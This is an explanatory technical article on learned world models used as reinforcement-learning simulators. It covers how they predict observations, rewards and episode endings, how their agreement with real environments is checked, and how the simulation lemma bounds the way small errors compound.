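# Learned world models as simulators: how predicted observations, rewards and episode endings compare with the real environment

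## What it means to use a learned model as the environment

A learned world model is a neural network that imitates an environment. Researchers record an agent's interaction with a game, a website or a robot's surroundings and train the network on the recording. Given an action, the trained network predicts what the environment would have returned. World models are appealing mostly because reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, needs many trials. On a physical robot, these trials are slow, expensive, hard to reset and potentially unsafe (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026, *World Model for Robot Learning*). An agent that practises inside a world model avoids these problems, but it also trains on the model's incorrect predictions.

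A world model used as a simulator is a learned model that predicts what an environment returns after an action. The real environment is whatever the model imitates, even if that is itself a computer program such as a video game. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) uses the term "world model" more broadly, to include video generators and systems that output actions.

### Reset and step

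Reinforcement learning software usually represents an environment with two functions. Calling `reset` starts an episode and returns an initial observation. Calling `step(action)` takes one action and returns the next observation, a reward and a signal, often named "done", that indicates whether the episode is over. The agent uses these results to choose its next action, and the loop repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the open-source library Gymnasium's version of this interface as the standard for many environments.

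*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens inside a call to step. From its current state s, the environment draws the next state s′ from a transition function T(s, a), draws an observation from O(s′), and computes the reward R(s, a, s′). Another function checks whether s′ ends the episode. The call returns the observation, the reward and the result of that check, but not the state.

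For example, suppose an agent starts in a maze and must reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of −0.01, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The short route takes 10 steps and leads through a door, but in one episode out of five the door will not open. The route around the door takes 20 steps. A time limit stops any episode at 100 steps.

The state of this maze is everything that determines what happens next: the layout, the agent's position, and whether the door opens today. The observation is what the agent receives, such as a picture of the neighbouring cells. The picture shows the door but not whether it will open, so the task is partially observable (formally, a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes the related difficulty that one image of a door can correspond to many places in a building,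 each of which may require a different action. State and observation also differ in text environments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, give the example of a closed drawer in ALFWorld, a household task played in text. The drawer's contents affect later events even though no observation has mentioned them.

A policy is the rule, usually a network, that the agent uses to choose actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. It is 0.90 for the short route, 0.80 for the way round, and −1.00 for an agent that wanders until the time limit. Learners often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the two routes are worth about 0.82 and 0.64, so discounting widens the gap between them. Many learners train on the advantage, which is how much better an action or attempt did than the average used for comparison.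 If two attempts return 0.90 and 0.80, their advantages are +0.05 and −0.05.

An episode can terminate because the agent has reached a state, such as the goal, after which no further reward is available, or it can be truncated by a time limit. If the time limit stops an agent one step from the goal, that position still has a value of 0.99, and a learner should add an estimate of that value to the rewards it has counted. A learner that mistakes the truncation for a termination adds zero and comes to treat a good position as worthless. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, a driver can cross it on course for a crash without losing any reward. If the line only truncates the episode, the learner should drive as though the race continued.

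OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, did not clearly separate termination from truncation. Current libraries return a separate flag for each, and *Jaxnasium* (2026) also stores the last observation of a finished episode so that the learner can still estimate that observation's value after a truncation. A counter outside the environment can apply a time limit, so of these two signals a world model has to predict only termination. From here on, "done" means the termination signal.

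### A learned model behind the same calls

A world model can implement the same two functions. Hou and colleagues write its output as a triple (ô, r̂, d̂) of predicted observation, reward and termination signal, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the task instruction and the history of observations and actions. The real environment computes its outputs from the state, but the model usually has only the history and must infer or guess the rest. Adding the model's predictions to the history and using that to predict the next step produces a rollout.

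Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a learned model as the environment for a scenario from the shooting game VizDoom in which the player dodges fireballs. Their network predicted a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player had died. They wrapped the network in the Gym interface, trained an agent entirely inside it, and then moved the agent to the actual game without changing the calls. The score was the number of steps survived, so the predicted death determined both the reward and the end of the episode. Language models can also serve as environments in text. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) begins its prompt with "You are the environment" and instructs the model to produce the exact observation the real environment would, including errors and failures.

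An agent cannot tell from the form of these calls whether it is in a learned model or the real environment, but the information passed through them can differ. Ha and Schmidhuber gave their agent access to the predicting network's internal memory, which they compared to letting a player read the game engine's memory. Li and colleagues' model merges two of the outputs into one value, which is 1 for a successful finish and 0 for everything else, so an unfinished episode and a failed one look the same. Many models return only pictures, whereas conventional simulators supply rewards and collision events directly. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) found that 45 of 163 papers that built learned models explicitly report any sensor output beyond ordinary colour images. The same survey found little evidence on whether learned simulators produce the same results when run twice from the same random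 seed, as conventional simulators commonly can.

Resetting a learned model requires a starting state for the new rollout, and one solution is to take it from the real environment. Li and colleagues supply a full description of the initial state in two of their five environments, so the model has less to guess about drawers. A model that starts from only a first observation has a harder task, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of a model given the full state.

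### Dyna

The first general statement of the idea of learning from model-generated experience is Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published around 1990. His paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* shows a switch between a box marked "world" and a box marked "world model". On each pass, the system decides whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical, picks a state and an action, and gets the next state and the reward from the corresponding box. It learns from both kinds of experience by the same rule, and also uses the real ones to update the model. Sutton credited earlier work, including his own with Andrew Barto in 1981, for results on adding a world model to a reinforcement learner.

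His test was a maze of 6 by 9 cells with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The system took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for every real one. With 100 hypothetical steps, it had generally found the best path and was following it by its fourth trip. With none, each trip taught it only about one further step of the route, counting back from the goal.

Dyna's model had to do less than the models in later systems. Each hypothetical experience was a single step from a chosen state, so an error could not feed into the next prediction. The model also didn't have to learn a termination signal, because reaching the goal returned the agent to the start. But one weakness was already visible when Sutton opened a shortcut in a maze that his agents had learned. Only the version with a bonus for retrying long-neglected actions found the shortcut, while the others kept using the old route.

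### Three uses and the outputs they need

Training a policy inside the model is the most demanding use. The learner adjusts the policy to maximise the predicted return, so it depends on all three outputs. The observations determine what the policy learns to respond to, the rewards determine what it pursues, and the termination signal determines how many rewards it can collect. Suppose a model of the maze always predicts that the door opens. A policy trained there heads for the door every time and scores 0.90. In the real maze, it scores 0.90 in four episodes out of five. In the fifth, it scores −1.00 if it keeps pushing at the shut door until time runs out. Its average is then 0.52, well below the 0.80 from taking the way round. This is model exploitation, in which a policy scores well in the model by using the model's error but scores badly in the real environment.

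Some training needs fewer outputs from the world model. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), the agent writes a complete solution to a research task, and a language model predicts the result of executing it. The pipeline extracts a score from that prediction, subtracts the average score of the group of attempts, and trains the agent on the difference. The calculation uses only these scores and no intermediate observations.

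A second use is to evaluate an existing policy. The model must produce observations good enough that the policy behaves as it usually does, and it must correctly predict how the episode ends. The exact reward at each step matters less. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a model this way to search for situations in which a trained agent fails. It adapts a model built for training policies by adding a way to start an episode from a chosen configuration and a prediction of failure alongside termination. Evaluation can mislead when the policy was trained in the same model, because the same errors can affect both training and evaluation. The model with the always-open door scores the door policy at 0.90 and the way round at 0.80, so it favours the mistaken policy that it was used to train. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* that a model used to train a policy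 cannot by itself certify that policy.

Planning before acting can require the least from a learned model. A planner proposes several actions, the model predicts where each leads, and the planner executes the most promising one. In *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), the planner compares predicted outcomes with an image of the goal, so the model doesn't need to predict rewards. The predictions only need to rank the candidate actions correctly. A planner that replans also receives a real observation after each action, so if a door fails to open, the next plan starts from the closed door.

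### A ladder of checks

Researchers test agreement between a model and its environment in four main ways. In each successive test, the model or the policy determines more of the episode.

The simplest check is one-step prediction. The evaluator gives the model a real history and an action, then compares its output with what the environment returned. Li and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if the observation and the reward both match exactly. The outputs can also be scored separately, and accuracy can differ between them. On ScienceWorld, a text environment of science tasks, *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports a model that predicted 84–86% of observations exactly but only 73–75% of episode endings. That model kept training alongside the policy. A fixed copy's accuracy on observations fell from 81% to 68% as the policy paired with it changed,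 a sign of distribution shift, the difference between the situations a model was trained on and those the current policy visits. An average over steps can also hide an error on an important step. If a recorded agent tries the shut door once in a 30-step episode, the model with the always-open door gets the other 29 steps right and scores 97%.

Open-loop replay gives the model the real history only at the start. The evaluator then runs the recorded actions through the model, lets it build on its own predictions, and compares the result with the recorded trajectory. Now the single mistake at the door puts the agent on the wrong side of it, and later predictions start from the wrong place. One-step tests cannot detect this growth in error, which is called compounding error. Under partial observability, a mismatch with one trajectory does not prove that the model has the odds wrong, because a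 model that guesses "open" may be wrong about this recording and right about four others like it. The actions also come from the policy that made the recording, and that policy may never go where a new policy goes.

A stricter test lets an agent act inside the model and then executes the same actions in the real environment. An episode that succeeds in the model but fails when executed is a false success, and the reverse is a false failure. Li and colleagues summarise the outcome as a consistency ratio, the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the success rate of the same agent acting directly in the real environment. If an agent solves 80 of 100 mazes directly and 60 of 100 replayed sequences work, the ratio is 0.75. The ratio can exceed 1 when planning in the model produces better action sequences than acting directly. Because the replayed actions are fixed in advance, the agent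 cannot change course if, for example, a door that was open in the model is shut in the real environment.

Comparing a policy's score in the model with its score in the real environment lets the policy react to whatever each environment returns. *WoVR+* (2026) ran two robot policies on three tasks, with 120 attempts in the model and 120 on the physical robot for each combination of policy and task, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of success rates. This comparison comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but it requires the most real trials and is the least informative about causes. Ten false successes and ten false failures in a hundred episodes cancel out, so the model's success rate matches the real one exactly. A high score also does not show that the model has learned how the environment works. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested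 leading models on systems with simple, well-defined dynamics and found that none solved the task by modelling those dynamics faithfully.

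## How the next state, the reward and the ending are learned

Each recorded step in the real environment gives a learned world model one training example, which consists of the history so far, the action, and the observation, reward and termination signal that the environment returned. In the maze, an episode through the open door gives ten examples. The first nine have a reward of −0.01 and a termination signal of 0, and the last has a reward of 0.99 and a termination signal of 1.

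Training adjusts the network so that it gives a high probability to what the environment returned. The loss for one step is typically a sum of three terms, one for each output:

L = −ln p(o′ | history, action) − ln p(r | history, action) − ln p(d | history, action)

When the agent tries the door, it opens in four episodes out of five. A model that gives "open" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when the door opens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when it doesn't, or 0.50 on average. A model that gives "open" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 when the door opens and 4.61 when it doesn't, or 0.93 on average. This kind of loss therefore favours a model with the right probabilities over one that is almost certain of the most likely outcome.

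The three outputs usually share most of one network, and each has its own small final network, called a head. The reward and ending heads are much alike across models. The part that predicts the next state varies much more, depending on the type of observation.

### State vectors

When an observation is a short list of numbers, such as a robot's joint angles and velocities, a network can predict the numbers directly. The simplest loss is the squared error, (ŷ − y)², which is smallest on average when the network predicts the mean outcome. If a door is open (1) 80% of the time and shut (0) otherwise, the best prediction is 0.8, even though the door is never in that position. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same averaging produces blurry frames in video.

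Many models instead predict a Gaussian distribution for each number, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Up to a constant, the loss is (y − μ)²/2σ² + ln σ. A larger σ reduces the penalty for an error but increases the ln σ term, so the network learns to predict about as much spread as the data contain. This works for sensor noise but not for the door, because a Gaussian has only one peak.

An ensemble is a set of such networks, each with its own random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the recording contains many examples and differ where it contains few, so disagreement is a warning that a prediction may be wrong. *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) names PETS, a 2018 method that uses an ensemble of probabilistic networks, as one of the pioneering methods in reinforcement learning with learned models.

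### Real histories in training, predicted ones in use

In one-step training, every example starts from a recorded history, which is called teacher forcing. The model is therefore not trained to handle its own mistakes in a rollout. Suppose a model of a walking robot predicts a foot position one centimetre too low, slightly inside the floor. That prediction becomes part of the next input, although no recording contains a foot in that position. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, call this a "fake" input, one that cannot occur in the real environment.

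One remedy is to train the model on its own predictions. Li, Krause and Hutter give their network a stretch of real history, let it predict N steps in a row while feeding each prediction back in, and compare all N with the recording:

L = (1/N) Σₖ αᵏ [Lₒ(o′ₜ₊ₖ, oₜ₊ₖ) + L_c(c′ₜ₊ₖ, cₜ₊ₖ)], for k from 1 to N

Lₒ measures the error in the predicted observation, and α sets how much weight later steps get. L_c measures the error in some extra signals, such as whether the robot's feet are touching anything. The training signal passes back through the whole chain of predictions, so the network learns how an early error affects later ones. Teacher forcing is the special case N = 1. For the four-legged robot ANYmal D, which runs at 50 steps per second, the network received 32 steps of history (0.64 seconds) and predicted the next 8 (0.16 seconds).

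Across a range of simulated manipulation and walking tasks, this training gave lower rollout errors than teacher forcing did with the same network. The network also had lower errors than a transformer and the recurrent state-space model that the Dreamer agents use, both trained with teacher forcing. When Li, Krause and Hutter trained the recurrent state-space model on its own predictions too, it performed about as well as their own network, so the training method seems to matter more than the architecture. The method scaled poorly to transformers because passing the training signal back through many predictions used too much memory.

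Asadi and colleagues train a separate function for each number of steps h up to a limit H, so predictions are never fed back in as inputs. Each function takes the real starting state and a sequence of h actions and predicts the state after the last one. The loss is the distance between that prediction and the recorded state. On three small control tasks with H = 8, agents that learned with this model did as well as or better than agents with a one-step model. The drawbacks are that training takes H times as much computation and that a rollout can't run past H steps.

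A third approach is to add noise to the history during training, so that the network learns to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. Adding noise takes little compute, but the noise only roughly resembles the model's own errors. It can train the network to handle a grainy picture, but not one that shows a door open when it should be shut.

### Compact states learned from images

An image contains far more numbers than a joint reading, and most of them don't affect what happens next. The Dreamer family of agents therefore learns a compact state and predicts that. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third generation, DreamerV3. At each step t, its model computes:

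- a memory of the past, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where a is the action
- a summary of the current image xₜ, drawn from an encoder q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- a guess at that summary without the image, drawn from p(zₜ | hₜ)
- the reward, a continuation flag and a reconstruction of the image, all from hₜ and zₜ

During training, the encoder has the real image. During a rollout there is no image, so the guess replaces the encoder's summary. The loss has to make the summary informative and the guess close to it:

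L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ) − ln p(rₜ) − ln p(cₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]) and L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and sg marks the distribution that the term leaves fixed. L_dyn moves the guess towards the encoder's summary, while L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, makes the summary easier to guess. With only these two terms, the encoder could produce the same summary for every image, which would be easy to guess but useless. L_pred discourages this because the summary must contain enough information to reconstruct the image and predict the other outputs. The floor also helps by switching off L_dyn and L_rep when the divergence is below 1.

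But the floor can distort the odds. Suppose the door is the only unpredictable thing in the picture, and the encoder always recognises whether it is open. Any guess between 37% and 63% for "open" keeps the divergence below 1 whether the door is open or shut, so L_dyn stays at its minimum of 1. The correct guess of 80% gives a higher average L_dyn of 1.12, because the divergence is 1.61 when the door is shut. If other unpredictable things in the picture keep the divergence above 1, the floor has no effect and the correct odds give the lowest loss.

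Later designs changed most parts of this recipe. The second Dreamer replaced Gaussian summaries with categorical ones, according to *MuDreamer* (2024), which itself drops image reconstruction. Murphy lists versions that replace the recurrent network with a transformer or a structured state-space model. *M3* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separately trains an image encoder to turn each picture into a sequence of discrete tokens. A second network then predicts the next picture's tokens, with cross-entropy, −ln p(correct token), as the loss.

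In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) build DWELL from a pretrained vision-language model, which already has a rich internal representation of images. They train the model to predict its next internal state from the current one and an action. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted state and the state the model computes from the real next image. DWELL never reconstructs the image. To keep the states informative, a second loss ties them to the output of a separate, frozen image encoder.

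### Video frames

Some world models generate full video, often by diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture in several steps. Dreamer 4 works this way. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. An encoder first compresses each frame into a representation z₁. Training then mixes this with random noise z₀:

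z_τ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁

The network receives the mixture, the noise setting τ, the actions and the earlier frames, and predicts the clean z₁. The basic loss is the squared error ‖ẑ₁ − z₁‖². To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. This avoids the averaging of ordinary squared-error regression, because different starting noise can lead to different outcomes, such as an open door in one sample and a shut door in another.

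Standard diffusion models take 64 or more denoising steps per frame, which is too slow for training an agent. Dreamer 4 takes only four, because an extra loss trains the network so that one large step gives the same result as two half-size steps. Noise also helps with long rollouts. Each frame in a training sequence gets its own noise level, so the network learns to predict from imperfect histories. When generating frames, the model also adds a little noise to the past ones.

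Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap changed one part of their design at a time and measured the Fréchet video distance, which statistically compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. Lower scores are better. The starting design scored 306 with 64 steps but produced only 0.8 frames per second. Cutting the steps to four raised the score to 875, and the large-step training brought it back down to 329. Computing the loss on clean frames instead of on the direction from noise to frame lowered the score from 326 to 151, and giving more weight to less noisy examples lowered it to 102. The final model scored 57 at 21 frames per second. These scores measure how realistic the videos look as a group, so they don't show whether a particular action has the right result.

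A world model also has to learn from the data how actions affect what happens next. Dreamer 4 can learn from video without recorded actions by using a placeholder for each missing action. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it achieved 85% of the improvement in pixel accuracy that it got from having all the actions, and all of the improvement in structural similarity.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a smaller model in much the same way and traced its errors to different parts. Some errors arise in the encoder, before the model predicts anything. Given a maze layout that was not in the training data, the model can reproduce the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a different maze. In other cases, the model's predictions barely depend on the action, which they detect by shuffling the actions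 and checking whether the loss changes. They attribute both faults to gaps in the data. In their recordings, the 20 largest of 210 tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest supplied 0.7%, so they also trained a version that sampled every task equally.

### Text

When a language model serves as the environment, the history and action form the prompt, and the loss is the sum of −ln p(token) over the tokens of the recorded response. That response can also include the reward and whether the episode is over, so one loss can train all three outputs.

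This loss counts every token equally, so a reward that takes up one token of a 200-token response contributes one of the 200 terms. The loss also penalises a correct prediction that is worded differently from the recording. "The door won't budge" gets a high loss if the recorded text is "The door is stuck", though both mean the same to an agent.

### Rewards

Some world models don't need to learn the reward. Li, Krause and Hutter compute it from the predicted observation with a fixed formula, so all error in the reward comes from the predicted observation. The formula's main term is exp(−e²/0.25²), where e is the gap between the commanded and the actual speed. A gap of 0.1 gives 0.85 and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.02.

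A reward head can be trained with squared error, (r̂ − r)², if rewards stay within a narrow range. But in a game with rewards from 1 to 1,000, missing a reward of 1,000 produces a training signal a thousand times as strong as missing a reward of 1, and training can become unstable. Many models treat reward prediction as classification instead. The head assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of values, or bins, and the predicted reward is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities. With cross-entropy as the loss, the strength of the training signal depends on the probabilities, not on the size of the reward.

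The bins must cover the range of rewards, so these models first compress the scale. *Continuous Control for Searching and Planning with a Learned Model* (2020) follows the game-playing system MuZero and uses roughly the square root of the reward, with 21 bins at the whole numbers from −10 to 10. That covers rewards up to about 117. DreamerV3 uses a logarithm that also works for negative numbers:

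symlog(r) = sign(r) ln(|r| + 1), with the inverse symexp(x) = sign(x)(e^|x| − 1)

This barely changes the maze's reward of −0.01 but turns 1,000 into 6.9. Bins from −20 to 20 on this scale cover rewards up to about 485 million.

A reward usually falls between two bins. Two-hot encoding divides the target probability between them, with more going to the nearer one. For example, symlog turns a reward of 10 into ln 11 ≈ 2.398. If there are bins at 2 and 3, they get weights of 0.602 and 0.398. The weighted average of the bins is 2.398, which symexp turns back into 10.

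That calculation follows the first version of the DreamerV3 paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), except that the paper's 255 bins are only about 0.16 apart. A later revision and the 2025 journal version first convert the bin positions back to ordinary rewards, so the bins at 2 and 3 become 6.39 and 19.09, and then divide the weight on that scale. A reward of 10 then puts a weight of 0.716 on the lower bin and 0.284 on the upper one. PyTorch's *SymExpTwoHot*, an implementation of the encoding, uses the later method.

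Both versions predict 10 when the reward is always 10, but they differ when the reward is uncertain. If an action earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, a head trained by the first method averages the two on the logarithmic scale and predicts 2.3. A head trained by the later method predicts 5, the true average. An agent relying on the first head would therefore wrongly choose a certain reward of 3 over this gamble. The same problem affects any model that averages on the logarithmic scale, including Cohen and colleagues' formula.

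Cohen and colleagues also spread the target over more than two bins, by centring a Gaussian on the compressed reward and giving each bin the share of the area under the curve that falls inside it. With bins one unit wide and a standard deviation of 0.75, a reward of 10 gives the bins at 1, 2, 3 and 4 weights of about 0.11, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.07. They chose this method because earlier work had found it worked better than two-hot encoding for predicting returns.

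An untrained reward head can predict large rewards at random and delay learning, so DreamerV3 sets the head's final weights to zero at the start. Dreamer 4's reward head predicts the current reward and the next eight from the same internal state. Half of Dreamer 4's training sequences come from recordings in which the player completed one of the tasks, because successes are otherwise scarce and a head that misses them can still have a low average loss. The part that predicts video frames learns only from the other half, a random sample, because training on the successful recordings would make its predictions too optimistic. It also does not receive the agent's task as input, because it could then learn to predict that an agent trying to find a diamond finds one.

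The gap between real and predicted histories also affects rewards, because a reward head trained on states based on real images must work from predicted states during a rollout. In DWELL, Li, Bai and colleagues therefore train the reward head on predicted states. They start from a state based on a real image, run the model forward a random number of steps without further images, and compare the predicted reward with the recorded one.

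### Endings

The ending is a single yes-or-no output, so its head predicts one probability. DreamerV3 predicts continuation, c = 1 − d, with the usual cross-entropy loss for two outcomes:

−[c ln ĉ + (1 − c) ln(1 − ĉ)]

Only a termination should have the label c = 0, not a truncation.

The agent's learner uses the prediction to decide how much the future counts. DreamerV3 rolls the model forward 16 steps and works backwards from the last to calculate a return for each:

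Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here v is a separate network's estimate of the future return, γ = 0.997 is the discount, and λ sets the balance between that estimate and the rollout's rewards. The future return is reduced only by the discount when c is 1 and ignored when c is 0.

The predicted probability of continuation, c, multiplies the discount at every step, so small errors in it have large effects. With γ = 0.997, rewards count over a span of about 333 steps, or 1/(1 − γ). If the model predicts c = 0.99 on steps that never end the episode, the effective discount falls to 0.987 and the span to 77 steps. The model can also make the opposite error and predict that the episode continues after the maze's goal is reached. The learner then adds an estimated value for later steps, although no recording contains any.

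*TransDreamer* (2022) predicts the discount itself and gives that term its own weight in the loss. Such a weight can help because few recorded steps end an episode. Cohen and colleagues use a separate termination head trained with cross-entropy. Some newer models don't predict the ending. Dreamer 4's formula for the return includes the continuation flag c, but its network predicts only frames, actions, rewards and values. DWELL's training loss has no term for the ending either. In a task that ends on success, a predicted success reward can replace the ending signal, but it can't mark a failure that ends the episode early.

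### Training on matches with the real response

Two recent methods for language models train the world model with reinforcement learning instead of a token-by-token loss. The model's action is its prediction of the environment's next response, and its reward depends on how well that prediction matches what the environment returned.

RLVR-World (Wu et al., May 2025) starts with a language model already trained on example responses. The model writes several predictions for each recorded step, and each prediction gets a reward. A prediction's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and the model trains on these advantages. If two of eight predictions match the recording, their advantages are +1.73 and those of the other six are −0.58.

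Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,954 steps from 31 text games. A prediction counted as correct only if the next state, the reward and the completion flag all matched the game's. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct on 32.9% of steps before this training. Training with a reward of 1 for each full match raised that to 57.0%, and training with a reward tailored to the task raised it to 63.2%, close to the 64.8% of the much larger GPT-4.

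Most of the gain came from steps on which the action changed nothing. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 83.7% on those steps, but only from 24.2% to 33.8% on steps that changed the state, where GPT-4 scored 51.6%. The overall figures imply that about 59% of the test steps changed nothing, and that these steps contributed about 26 of the 30 points gained. Predicting when an action will have no effect is useful, but an agent makes progress on the steps that change the state.

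The same method also improved predictions of web pages and robot video. For web pages, the reward was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes the model found. It rose from 49.9% to 65.1%. For video, the reward was the negative of the difference between predicted and real frames. The share of predictions that just repeated the previous frame fell from 48.6% to 9.9%. A standard measure of perceptual error fell from 14.8 to 13.4 after a few hundred training steps, whereas continuing ordinary training for 150,000 steps lowered it only to 14.5.

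A reward for exact matches can, however, favour a model with the wrong odds. If a model predicts "open" with probability q, its chance of matching the recorded door is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q). A model that always predicts "open" therefore matches 80% of the time, while a model with the correct odds matches only 68% of the time. The token-by-token loss is lower for the model with the correct odds. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits this effect, but Wu and colleagues' video results suggest that training does narrow the range of predictions somewhat. A single prediction from their trained model beat the best of five from the base model, but with 100 predictions from each, the base model's best was better.

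*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces RWML, which accepts predictions that are close in meaning to the real response. A separate language model converts both into vectors, and the prediction gets a reward of 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise. The training data come from the model's own attempts at tasks. RWML has a quickly trained model predict each example ten times to identify those that are too easy, then drops most of the easy ones. The model that learns to predict also serves as the agent.

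RWML raised the agent's success rate from 13.0% to 32.6% on the household tasks of ALFWorld, and from 31.9% to 38.8% on the customer service tasks of τ² Bench. Further training with rewards for completing tasks brought the rates to 87.9% and 43.7%, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for the same training without RWML. Ordinary next-token training on the same data reduced success on ALFWorld to 2.8%, but that version also didn't reason before predicting, so the next-token objective may not be the only cause. These figures measure how well the agent acts, which can improve even if its predictions aren't accurate enough to replace the environment.

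## Theory of how small errors add up over an episode

A training loss measures a world model's error one step at a time, but a policy's return depends on the whole episode. If a model predicts every reward 0.01 too high, its return is 1 too high after 100 steps. An error in the next state can affect the return more, because it also changes the later observations and rewards and the episode's ending. Several theorems put an upper limit, or bound, on the gap between the model's return and the real one, given the size of the one-step errors.

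### The simulation lemma

The best known of these theorems is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It concerns one fixed policy that starts from the same state in the model and in the real environment. If the model has only a history, that history replaces the state.

Let V(s) be the policy's expected discounted return from state s in the real environment, and V̂(s) its expected return in the model. Each is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

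V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

The sums run over possible next states s′, and the rewards and probabilities already take the policy's choice of action into account. Subtracting the first line from the second and rearranging gives:

V̂(s) − V(s) = [r̂(s) − r(s)] + γ Σ [P̂(s′|s) − P(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

The gap therefore consists of the error in this step's reward, the effect of moving to the wrong next states, and the gap from the next state onwards.

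Bounding the effect of wrong next states requires a measure of how much P̂ and P differ. One such measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set into the other. If a door opens 80% of the time and the model predicts 99%, the distance is 0.19. Some papers leave out the half; *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), for example, uses the full sum and divides by two in the bound instead.

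Let ε_r be the largest reward error in any state, ε_T the largest total variation distance, and B the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. Moving a share ε_T of the probability from the best state to the worst changes the expected value by ε_T B, and no other change of that size costs more. If Δ is the largest gap from any state, then:

Δ ≤ ε_r + γ ε_T B + γΔ

Δ ≤ (ε_r + γ ε_T B) / (1 − γ)

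The second line is the simulation lemma. The maze example shows the same arithmetic for a single step. In the real maze, the door is shut with probability 0.2. The door policy's return is −1.00 when the door is shut and 0.90 when it is open. The model treats the door as always open, so it overestimates the policy's expected return by 0.2 × 1.90 = 0.38, predicting 0.90 instead of 0.52.

The lemma needs no separate term for the termination signal, because an ending is equivalent to a move to an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which gives no reward. A wrong ending is then a transition error, and it can be as large as the whole remaining value. If an agent can expect another 100 points and the model gives a false 1% chance that the episode ends now, the predicted value drops by about 1 point, as much as if the model had left out a reward of 1. If the model misses a real ending,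 the error is whatever value it predicts after that point. When rewards are negative, a false ending can make a policy look better than it is. For example, an agent pushing at the shut door loses 0.01 per step, so a model that ends the episode early underestimates the total loss.

### A bound as large as the whole range

Suppose the discount is 0.99 and every reward is between 0 and 1. Values then lie between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With a reward error of 0.01 and a total variation error of 0.01, the lemma gives:

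(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 100) / 0.01 = 1 + 99 = 100

Although the model places 99% of the probability correctly at every step, the bound allows a gap of 100, the largest possible, as it would for a model that got everything wrong.

Nearly all of the 100 comes from the transition error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this error's coefficient grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), because a longer horizon means more steps where an error can occur and more value to lose at each one. The reward error's coefficient grows only linearly with the horizon. At a discount of 0.9, the same two errors give a bound of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, a tenth of the range.

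Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace part of the excess to the derivation. It lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step and ignores how much the model has misplaced already. After 200 steps the total is 200%, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions, which shrinks by at most 1% per step, so at least 13% is left after 200 steps. Their bound, with ε_T as total variation, is:

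Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_r) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T))

In the example, this bound is about 50 instead of 100. No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In their case, the real environment gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The model gives 0.99 per step and has a 1% chance at each step of entering a state with no reward from then on. Entering that state is equivalent to a false episode ending, so a false ending can be as damaging as any transition error of the same size. The chance of a false ending acts like heavier discounting, which is also why a continuation probability of 0.99 shortened DreamerV3's horizon so much.

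*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that progress requires training models differently, since a tighter analysis of the same errors won't help much. But learned models tend to do better than the bound because their errors are rarely arranged in the worst possible way.

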